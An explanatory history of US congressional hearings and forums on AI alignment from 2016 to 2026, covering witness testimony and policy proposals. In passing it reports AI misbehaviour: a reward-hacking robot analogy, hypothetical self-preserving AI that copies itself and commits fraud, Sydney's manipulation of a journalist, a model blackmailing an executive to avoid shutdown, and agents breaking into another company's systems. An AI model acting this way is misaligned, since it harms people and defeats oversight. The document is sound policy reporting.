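# How AI alignment became a subject of US congressional hearings

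## Background: alignment, congressional hearings, and the years before 2023

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Computer scientists were already working on the problem in November 2016, when a Senate subcommittee held what its chairman called the first congressional hearing on AI. The problem came up there in a few lines of written testimony and in a question about the *Terminator* films. In September 2026, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing titled *Rogue AI*. Its witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test AI models for misaligned behavior.

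### What alignment means

Suppose an office buys a cleaning robot whose makers trained it with a score that rises as its camera records less dirt. The robot can raise its score by wiping the floor, but covering the lens also works and takes less time. If it covers the lens, it does exactly what its makers rewarded and the floor stays dirty, even though no part has failed and no outsider has tampered with the machine. The makers wanted a clean office but could not express that goal in a form a machine can use, so they rewarded something close to it.

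Misuse is a different problem. A chatbot that gives a thief good advice about locks is serving its user's goal, though probably against the wishes of the company that built it. Because developers, users and the public can want different things, calling a system "aligned" means little without specifying whose goals it is aligned with.

An office manager would find the covered lens within a day, but researchers expect the problem to become harder to manage as systems grow more capable. A more capable system can find more ways of raising its score, including ways its makers never considered. Its makers also have more trouble checking its work, especially when it does things they can't do themselves. And people give capable systems bigger jobs with less supervision, so a mistake can do more harm. Eric Horvitz, then head of Microsoft's main research laboratory, made this last point to the Senate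 in 2016. Horvitz (2016) wrote in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* that as systems gain competence and autonomy, the values behind their decisions need to be aligned with those of people and society at large.

In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) described a decade of work on how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He wants to prevent loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. His question assumes that AI systems will become more powerful than people. Witnesses in the hearings before 2023 disagreed about that assumption.

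### How a hearing works

A hearing is a formal session at which a congressional committee takes statements from witnesses and questions them, normally in public and for a printed record. *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the research office that serves Congress, describes hearings as the main formal method committees use to collect and analyze information early in policymaking. The service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2009) notes that senators also hold them to draw attention to an issue, oversee agencies and investigate wrongdoing.

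The chair of a committee or subcommittee calls the hearing and belongs to the majority party, so the majority decides the subject, the date and most of the witness list. A House rule entitles the minority to call its own witnesses on one hearing day. The rule dates to the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 and, before that, to proposals by a joint committee on the organization of Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The chair still picks the day and place, decides whether the minority's witnesses appear singly or on a panel, and may add others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*. Senate rules also let minority senators call witnesses, though the Service's *Hearings in the U.S. Senate* describes the chairs' discretion there as broad. A list of hearings on AI therefore partly reflects which subjects committee chairs considered worth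 examining.

Witnesses submit a written statement beforehand and give only a short summary aloud, so the written statement often contains more of the argument. Each House member may then question each witness for up to five minutes. Some House chairs call on members by seniority and others by order of arrival (Hudiburg, 2025, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules that Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*). A member with three topics to cover in five minutes will cut long answers short, including technical ones.

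Most House committees rarely put witnesses under oath. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), sworn testimony appears to be more common at investigative hearings, though a few committees swear in every witness by tradition. If an invited witness declines to come, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify.

A congressional hearing does not make law. A bill becomes law only after the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or after both chambers override a veto. A committee can hold hearings for years without voting on anything. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, acknowledged at a September 2023 hearing that the goal was legislation. According to the Senate record, he asked people to see that hearing and two earlier ones on AI as "a means to that end".

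Members of Congress also learn about AI in less formal settings. At a briefing, officials or experts inform members or their staff, often in private. A roundtable is a discussion among members and guests without the timed turns of a hearing, and "forum" is a looser word for a similar but larger meeting. Anyone can look up what a witness said at a hearing, but these meetings usually leave no official transcript, so accounts of what was said often depend on the memory of those present. The best-known series on AI was the AI Insight Forums, hosted by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. According to *Transcript* (Miller, 2023), a record of the September 2023 hearing, the first forum took place one day after that hearing.

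### "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence," November 2016

On November 30, 2016, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a hearing on artificial intelligence before the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. His office's press release, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the first hearing focused solely on the subject. The word "solely" matters because six months earlier members of both chambers had attended the Joint Economic Committee's hearing *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016).

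Cruz's opening statement was about economic growth and rivalry with other countries. He cited a consultancy's forecast that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 and warned against ceding leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments". Cruz had invited five witnesses. According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), four testified: Horvitz; Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University; Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory; and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory.

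The written statements covered safety in more depth than the spoken session did. Horvitz's was mostly about hospitals, cars and jobs, but one part dealt with systems that might "perform costly, unintended actions". The possible causes it listed included attackers interfering with a system and situations that its designers had not accounted for. Horvitz also mentioned, without endorsing it, the fear that a system could alter its own mechanisms. The statement suggested ordinary engineering remedies: mathematical proofs that a program will stay within set limits, monitoring while it runs, and designs that fail safely. The sentence on aligned values appeared in a separate passage about ethics, which used the example of a self-driving car weighing the risk to its passengers against the risk to pedestrians.

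In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, the OpenAI co-founder told senators that the field was moving from narrow systems, which do one thing well, to general ones, which would solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. He acknowledged that advanced AI "has seemed just around the corner for decades". Citing the internet, whose builders had treated security as an afterthought, he urged AI developers to deal with safety, security and ethics as early as possible. He asked the government to fund basic research, run contests, measure progress and meet regularly with industry, but he did not ask for rules.

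Brockman and Horvitz both cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in the footnotes to their Senate testimony. The paper, which researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had published that summer, describes the alignment problem in its modern form. Its running example is an office cleaning robot that satisfies its instructions in the wrong way.

At the hearing, Cruz asked how worried people should be about AI in general. Route Fifty (2016) reported that he then asked, "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?", referring to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also asked about a remark by Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, that building AI might amount to "summoning the demon". Horvitz replied that Hollywood had encouraged a good deal of hyperbole and that nothing like Skynet was possible with current technology. But he thought some basic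 questions already deserved work, including how to stop systems from changing their own programming.

Moore compared existing systems to "idiot savants" that could search only the space people defined for them. According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), Brockman guessed that general AI might be "ten to a hundred years away" and preferred to start with questions that people could answer now. A senator could take such a wide range as a warning or as a reason to wait.

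According to CRA, all the panelists agreed that there was no imminent threat but good reason to begin thinking about one. The senators accepted this reassurance and turned to other subjects. John Thune, who chaired the full committee, asked how the country could win the "talent war" for AI researchers. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, was worried about jobs. "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" he asked, according to Inverse. The most common advice to the senators was to spend more federal money on basic research.

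### The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017

A year later, on December 12, 2017, Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey and Representatives John Delaney and Pete Olson introduced a bill that would have written general AI into a statute. They announced it in a press release, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017). On the same day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on machine learning, whose printed record is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019).

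The Senate text of the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "notional future artificial intelligence system" whose apparently intelligent behavior is at least as advanced as a person's "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". Its definition of narrow AI covers particular uses such as translation, strategy games and self-driving vehicles. A machine that outperformed every engineer and every lawyer would not qualify as AGI under this definition if its emotional behavior were less advanced than a person's.

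The bill made little further use of the term. It would have created an advisory committee of 19 voting members, drawn from universities, industry, civil society and labor, to advise the Secretary of Commerce on the development of general and narrow AI. The committee could have revised the definitions, and its first report would have been due within 540 days of enactment. Its study topics included investment, jobs, bias, privacy, ethical standards and the government's use of data. None of the listed topics concerned whether a general system would do what people intended or whether they could stop it, although a catch-all clause let the committee add topics.

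The bill called AGI "notional", meaning that it existed only as an idea, which was true in 2017 and implies no date. A legal commentary on Mondaq read too much into the word when it took it as a concession that AGI was "not happening any time soon". The commentary also called the distinction between the two kinds of AI "nice but unnecessary", and the sponsors had indeed included AGI as a category without attaching any question about it. The Senate version never came out of the Commerce Committee, and the bill tracker LegiScan (2017) lists it as dead. ProPublica (2017) dates the last major action on the House version to May 22, 2018.

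### The House Science Committee hearing, June 2018

Several committees held AI hearings in 2018. One of the first was the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018), in February. The fullest early exchange on artificial general intelligence (AGI) came on June 26, when two House Science subcommittees met jointly for just under two hours. The official transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), records the opening remarks of the chair, Virginia Republican Barbara Comstock, who said AGI was decades away. She then asked whether people might one day "lose control over machines of our own creation", a question she called farfetched but one that scientists were discussing. She said her constituents cared about "less existential issues": cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

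Three witnesses appeared. A fourth, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon, had a medical emergency and sent written testimony. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, thought general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who was also working at Google, called for "human-centered AI", by which she meant technology that supports human skills and is built by a far more diverse group of people.

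Brockman returned and was more definite than before. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Unlike the test in the 2017 bill, this definition is based on output and does not mention emotions. He began his case for taking AGI seriously with data, algorithms and computing power, the three things on which all AI systems depend. OpenAI had found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. He said the usual pace of improvement in computer chips would have produced about a twelvefold increase over the same period. OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five more years on hardware that already existed. He did not know whether that would be enough to produce AGI, but said "we can't confidently rule it out".

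The argument shows that one ingredient of AGI was growing extraordinarily fast, but it does not establish how much of that ingredient AGI would require.

Brockman then told the subcommittees that the core danger of AGI was rapid change. He named three causes: "machines pursuing goals that are mis-specified by their operator", malicious people subverting the systems, and an economy that grew for its own sake. The first is the same problem as the cleaning robot's, and no member asked him what it meant.

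Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, came closest to testing the disagreement between the witnesses when he asked why Brockman and the GAO differed so much about general AI. Brockman repeated the figures on computing. Persons answered that many in the field were "mildly skeptical", because real problems are so complex and human intelligence is hard to imitate when nobody has properly defined it. Lipinski, short of time, interrupted him to ask about jobs. Bill Foster, another Illinois Democrat and a former particle physicist, later pointed out that the GAO's panel of experts had met a year earlier, which in AI was long enough for opinions to become outdated. He wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, an in-house source of scientific advice that it had stopped funding in the 1990s.

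Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked whether the worst-case scenarios deserved concern. Brockman compared the question to asking about the internet in the late 1950s and listed malicious use, technology built unsafely, and unhappiness over who owned the systems and what values they had. Persons warned against basing the agenda on science fiction. Veasey then asked about malicious actors. Elizabeth Esty, a Connecticut Democrat, said that general AI was the real issue for her, then asked about diversity and centers for ethics. Li replied that waking up in 20 years to find the same lack of diversity among the people leading the technology "would be my doomsday scenario".

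The word "aligned" came up once in this sense, late in the session, in answer to a question about crime. Brockman said that if people could hack AI systems, or cause them to do things "not aligned with the value of the operator", the result could be disruption on a very large scale. He was describing harm that begins with an attacker. Horvitz's written testimony of 2016 had used the word to refer to the values of society as a whole. Within two years, Congress had therefore received the word in two senses, and neither quite described a system that goes wrong without being attacked.

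On policy, Brockman again asked for measurement, so that the government could rely on forecasts "rather than intuition". When Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether AI needed its own federal agency, the answer was no, because existing agencies were well placed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later asked senators for regulation in May 2023. Competition was the only subject on which a member pressed all three witnesses for a yes or no. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in a bad spot, and all three said yes.

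### From 2019 to 2026

The House Science Committee returned to AI in June 2019 with a hearing on its social and ethical implications. Jack Clark of OpenAI testified, but the discussion was about bias, the changing nature of work and the economy, according to *House Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, a summary by COSSA, an association of social scientists. Regulation became a subject in its own right in 2023, after OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT. Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held several hearings that year, including the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) in July, at which Russell testified. Former insiders testified in September 2024, including Toner (2024), who had sat on OpenAI's board. By May 2025 the mood in the Senate Commerce Committee was different, and Altman and other executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach,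 Tech Policy Press reported.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 25, 2016 | Joint Economic Committee hearing on robots and automation |
| November 30, 2016 | Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" |
| December 12, 2017 | Introduction of the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act; Senate hearing on machine learning |
| February 14, 2018 | House Oversight subcommittee hearing, "Game Changers" |
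| June 26, 2018 | House Science hearing with Brockman, Li and Persons |
| June 26, 2019 | House Science hearing on the social and ethical implications of AI |
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing with Altman |
| July 25, 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, "Principles for Regulation" |
| September 12, 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing with executives of Microsoft and Nvidia |
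| September 13, 2023 | First AI Insight Forum in the Senate (not a hearing) |
| September 17, 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives" |
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce hearing on AI competitiveness with Altman and other executives |
| September 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee hearing, "Rogue AI" |

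## Researchers who testified that alignment is unsolved

On July 25, 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell told Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law that the alignment problem was unsolved. They fully explained what it means for a machine to pursue a mis-specified goal, which no member of the House Science subcommittees had asked Brockman to explain in 2018. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for his work on deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT. Russell teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote a standard textbook on AI.

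### The case for alarm

Their case rests on four premises: developers cannot fully specify what they want, good behavior in tests does not guarantee good behavior elsewhere, competition rewards speed, and a mistake with a far more capable system may be irreversible.

*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. No contract can list every circumstance, so a contractor can keep to the letter of it and still not deliver what the client wanted. Bengio added that lawmakers have seen companies treat statutes the same way. The comparison also shows why a system intelligent enough to work out what people meant might still not do it, since a contractor may understand the client's intent and exploit the loophole anyway.

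Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) gave the example of the systems that choose what people see on social media. Companies trained these systems to maximize clicks, and in his account the systems learned to manipulate users into becoming more predictable. He told the senators this as fact, but in his written testimony he wrote that the support comes from theory and simulations, because the platforms' secrecy has prevented large experiments.

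Russell thought the problem was worse with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody gives them an explicit goal. Developers train them to imitate human writing. People write to persuade, to sell, to win office or to find a spouse, so a model that imitates them well may pick up similar aims. Developers then reward good answers and penalize bad ones. Bengio told a Senate forum that December that nobody can verify exactly which goals this process leaves in the system (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

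Tests cannot settle the matter, because good results do not always carry over to new situations. Russell's research group had studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with a legal but unusual style of play that a human opponent would have countered easily. A highly rated program can therefore still have a serious weakness. This was a failure of skill, however, and a system that loses its skill in unfamiliar situations is unlikely to be able to take control of anything. It would be more worrying if a system kept its skill in new situations but stopped pursuing the intended goal.

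Russell's closest example of this was Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In a long conversation, it repeatedly told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Its English stayed fluent throughout. Russell thought something in the conversation had activated a goal that the model had picked up from human writing. That is plausible, but nobody could confirm it by looking inside the model. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and the third witness that day, agreed that the science of testing was in its infancy.

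Russell cited an investor's count of eight organizations that had raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to build AGI, about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget over the same period. He put the value of general-purpose AI at about $14 quadrillion and compared it to a magnet that pulls harder as the field gets closer. A company that stops to study its system loses ground to one that carries on. Bengio's December statement adds that organizations using AI may hand over decisions because their rivals have done so, and supervise less because supervision costs money. These figures show a strong incentive to build AGI, but they don't show how much safety work companies will skip. Bengio also wrote that solving alignment would have "tremendous commercial value", which gives companies some reason to attempt it.

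Bengio argued that mistakes in alignment could be irreversible, partly because a system pursuing almost any goal may conclude that it cannot succeed if someone turns it off, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. He asked the senators to imagine such a system with superhuman programming skills, an internet connection and a bank account. It might copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud or pay people to help it. Developers usually close a loophole after something has exploited it, but with superhuman AI, he wrote, "we may only have a few chances of getting the alignment right".

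Ordinary software also has badly specified goals and imperfect tests, and companies respond by issuing fixes. The case for alarm therefore depends heavily on the claim that some mistakes with AI would prevent anyone from fixing them. That claim is about systems far more capable than any in 2023.

### What Bengio and Russell asked for

Bengio reasoned that a catastrophe requires people with access to a powerful system, a harmful goal, the intelligence to plan, and a means of acting in the world, and that governments could address each of these. He called for licensing companies and people with access to highly capable systems, registering models above a set amount of training computation, requiring independent audits, and banning powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe". He also wanted a worldwide treaty and a United Nations agency similar to the one for atomic energy. Since some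 people would ignore any rule, he proposed a network of secure, preferably non-profit laboratories in several countries to develop defenses against rogue AI.

Russell pointed out that AI systems were subject to far fewer regulations than sandwiches. But he admitted that nobody knew how to write a safety rule that would ban only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. He proposed to regulate behavior instead. A provider would have to withdraw a system from the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people, or helped terrorists build biological weapons. Providers would also need a working way to shut down a system and all its copies. Russell expected the threat of withdrawal to force companies to understand their own products, but he did not claim that a system that met these requirements would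 be safe.

Both men supported licensing and independent testing, and Russell argued at length for a new federal agency. They differed more on when regulators should act. Bengio's bans could stop a system before it had done anything wrong, while Russell's withdrawals would come only after it misbehaved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that some mistakes are irreversible. Russell did mention in his July testimony that makers of aircraft and medicines must show that their products are safe before selling them. By December, his central demand had become that developers prove to regulators that a system is safe before they release it (Russell, 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*).

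### What the senators asked

Five senators attended and questioned the witnesses in seven-minute turns. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Blumenthal said that the word he kept hearing from the public about AI was "scary", and that the written testimony had in a way reinforced people's nightmares. His first question was about threats to the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about faked videos of candidates and scam calls imitating a granddaughter's voice. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Russell about consumer privacy and then whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. Russell said it was not. Blackburn later raised the livelihoods of Nashville's songwriters.

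Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, used his first round of questions to ask about Google's stake in Anthropic. When Amodei described how the company trained its model to follow ethical principles, Hawley replied that what is ethical is "in the eye of the beholder" and depends on who controls the technology. He was at least as worried about the intentions of AI's makers as about the problem Bengio and Russell had come to explain, which was that a system might not do what its makers intend. He later asked about chips from Taiwan and about Kenyan workers whom contractors had paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen material for ChatGPT.

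Blumenthal returned to loss of control in his second turn. He described an AI that might, on its own, develop a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply, and asked whether humans could develop countermeasures. Bengio answered that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He mentioned calculations but did not explain them. Russell doubted that any government agency could match the money going into AI, which was one reason he wanted withdrawals that could put a careless company out of business.

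The witnesses also supported a duty to report serious failures. Blumenthal asked about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio said he had advocated open source throughout his career but wanted the government to define which systems were too dangerous to release without careful evaluation. When Hawley asked what Congress should do first, Russell called for a regulatory agency and the removal of systems that behave unacceptably. Bengio asked for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable.

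No senator challenged any of the four premises in the first two rounds of questions, and none of the three witnesses was a skeptic. All of them had signed a public statement that year calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

### The closed forum of December 2023

Skeptics attended the eighth AI Insight Forum, on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", which Schumer and three colleagues hosted on December 6, 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 participants besides Schumer, including Bengio, Russell, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, and several investors and policy researchers. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside an hour for long-term risks and an hour for solutions. He asked everyone to find new metaphors and stop comparing AI to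 fire, electricity and nuclear power.

Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the subject since 2000, gave the bleakest statement. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) accepted that AI systems at the time posed no existential threat. But he wrote that if developers built smarter-than-human AI with anything like their understanding at the time, loss of control "will result", and the most likely outcome was human extinction. He thought alignment might take generations of research. He asked for an international coalition whose members would not build such systems until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, and for controls on advanced chips to enforce the agreement.

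Bengio was less certain. He called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", and asked for an off switch that a regulator could trigger. The four premises support his view better than Bourgon's. They give reasons why control might fail, but concluding that it will fail also requires believing that nobody will find a partial solution or stop in time.

Other participants rejected the framing of the event. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, submitted a statement with a section headed "Claims That AI Developers Are Playing God Are Misleading" (Omaar, 2023, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*). Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, objected that a system can be perfectly aligned with a bad purpose. She wanted Congress to ask whose values AI systems should follow (Haven, 2023, *Written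 Statement of Janet Haven*).

Witnesses disagreed about whether people can understand the internal workings of deep learning systems. Russell wrote that these workings were "largely impossible to understand". Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, told the same senators on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that recent advances in the industry had "solved this problem", but he cited no research. Bengio, Bourgon and speakers at a 2026 Senate panel sided with Russell. The panel speakers said that researchers still lacked reliable ways to detect misaligned goals in advanced models.

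At a hearing, a senator could have compared the two claims and asked each man to defend his own. The forum's sessions were closed to the public (Axios, 2023), so if anyone did so there, the public cannot read the exchange. Even the attendance is slightly uncertain, because Axios's advance list included Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, who does not appear on Schumer's list of published statements. The format did have advantages, since participants could submit up to five pages and the discussion could stay on one subject for two hours, which it had not done at the July hearing.

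In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed four points on which "we can all agree". The last was that alignment research is key to decreasing existential risk and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. Yet one participant had written that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction, and Haven had written that such threats should not be Congress's main focus, though both may still have favored the research. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that participants remained divided over the threat from AGI and whether it would arrive soon.

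### Arguing from systems that do not exist

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund, was the participant who saw no path to extinction. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he complained that most arguments for extinction "boil down to 'it could happen.'" He wrote that he could not prove AI wouldn't wipe out humanity, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth wouldn't bring hostile aliens. Haven similarly called hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Both objected to using evidence from chatbots and recommendation systems to draw conclusions about machines that nobody had built.

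Ng proposed instead to list the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimate the probability of each and multiply the estimates. He gave less than 1 in 1,000 for a leading system adopting a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1 in 100 for other AI systems failing to notice or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 for the leading system gaining the means to do it. These upper limits multiply to 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng said that the calculation was only an illustration and that some of its assumptions were debatable.

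The method is useful because it shows where people disagree. Ng gave a low figure for the first step partly because advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, but Bengio's contractor also knows what the client wants. The figure for the second step assumes that other AI systems would act as guards. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a flaw in one may well be present in the rest, and the guards would then be much more likely to fail in the cases where they are needed. These objections don't produce a better estimate, but they do mean that the 1 in 10 million depends on alignment already working fairly well, which is the point in dispute.

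Bengio conceded part of the objection, writing in December that "there is a limit to how confident we can be" about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. Russell also conceded that he thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI. He thought language models were only part of what AGI required and that several breakthroughs were still missing, including a way for AI systems to manage their activity over long periods.

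Russell replied with a story from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy when so much money and talent are at work. The story shows that an expert can dismiss something as impossible a day before someone sees how it might be done. That doesn't mean AGI was near, and the history of AI includes many predictions that were too optimistic, as Brockman had admitted to the Senate in 2016.

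The stronger reply holds even without a reliable forecast. Bengio put human-level AI somewhere between a few years and a couple of decades away, and he expected laws, treaties and safety research to take longer than five years. If the short estimate was right, a government that waited for proof would start too late, whereas if it was wrong, a government that acted early would bear the burden of preparing sooner than necessary. Russell preferred to risk preparing too soon. Ng objected that early preparation would also do harm. He argued that heavy rules on the technology would entrench the largest companies and delay useful products, and that talk of extinction was already discouraging students from entering the field.

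Bengio and Ng also disagreed about the burden of proof. Bengio wanted regulators to treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer showed otherwise, as they do with a new drug. Ng considered it impossible to prove that a catastrophe cannot happen. But Bengio asked for evidence that a system was "sufficiently safe", much as a drug company must supply evidence from trials without having to prove that its product can never hurt anyone. As Russell had admitted, though, nobody yet knew what the equivalent trial for an AI system would measure.

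### Sanders's panel and briefing in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, held a panel in late April 2026 at which the AI researcher David Krueger described the danger of AI in terms of agents, models that use tools to act over many steps, often without a person approving each one. According to Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the event, panelists thought agents that work for long periods without oversight posed a greater risk than chatbots. Krueger said that researchers still had no reliable way to make a system pursue the intended goals or to tell when they had failed.

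Another speaker described a laboratory experiment that bears on Bengio's concession. A model searched a company's email to avoid being shut down, discovered an executive's affair and wrote a message using it as leverage. This is close to the behavior Bengio predicted from theory. But it is weaker evidence for his claim that self-preservation can arise from almost any goal, because according to the summary, the model's task was to remain active until a set time.

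Sanders, who had introduced a bill to pause AI development, next invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on September 16. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a week beforehand that Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra would attend. Hinton had shared the Turing Award with Bengio. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for greater caution about AI. He had already addressed senators at an Insight Forum on innovation, and *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) contains five policy recommendations. Cotra was one of the independent researchers who had investigated an incident that July in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

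In his letter to colleagues, Sanders wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" of the subject and mentioned a recent resignation from Anthropic over safety. The briefing was to last an hour, and no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The 2023 forums had also been closed, although the article suggested that they had been shaped by a pressure to perform for cameras that privacy would now remove. The speakers had changed more. Sanders's guests included a researcher who could describe a break-in that had already happened, whereas Bengio and Russell had asked senators in 2023 to prepare for systems that did not yet exist.

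## Company executives who asked for regulation, and what they asked for later

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models also asked Congress to act, but their requests changed more than the researchers' did. On May 16, 2023, ten weeks before Bengio and Russell testified, Sam Altman told the same subcommittee that the government should license companies like OpenAI. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous." In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits on their systems' capabilities.

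### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording that imitated his voice. ChatGPT had written the remarks, and voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio. Three witnesses then testified under oath: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, known for criticizing current AI methods.

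Altman (2023) was cautious in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. In it, he wrote that the government should "consider" licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", but did not ask for a new agency. He also wanted companies to test models before release and publish the results, experts to keep the standards up to date, and governments to cooperate across borders.

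The agency came up under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission, and asked whether AI needed something similar. Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about it. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, Altman gave him three:

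- a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away;
- safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers;
- audits by independent experts, who would check whether a model met the standards.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the threshold for licensing should be. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to train a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, and suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licenses for models approaching AGI, which he said might take a long time, and not for the models of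 2023.

The test for self-copying was the part of Altman's plan closest to the alignment problem, but it measures what a model can do, not which goals it pursues. Whether a model can copy itself does not show whether it would try to, or whether it has goals its developers did not intend. The plan would therefore have limited the damage a misaligned model could do without establishing whether any model was aligned.

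Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under her plan, the government would define which uses are high-risk and apply the strictest rules to those. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for riskier uses, would have to assess the system's effects and test it for bias. This works well for a program that screens job applicants. Hirono doubted that it would work for a chatbot, because a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud. The plan also gives regulators few ways to deal with a general-purpose model that misbehaves before anyone has chosen a use for it.

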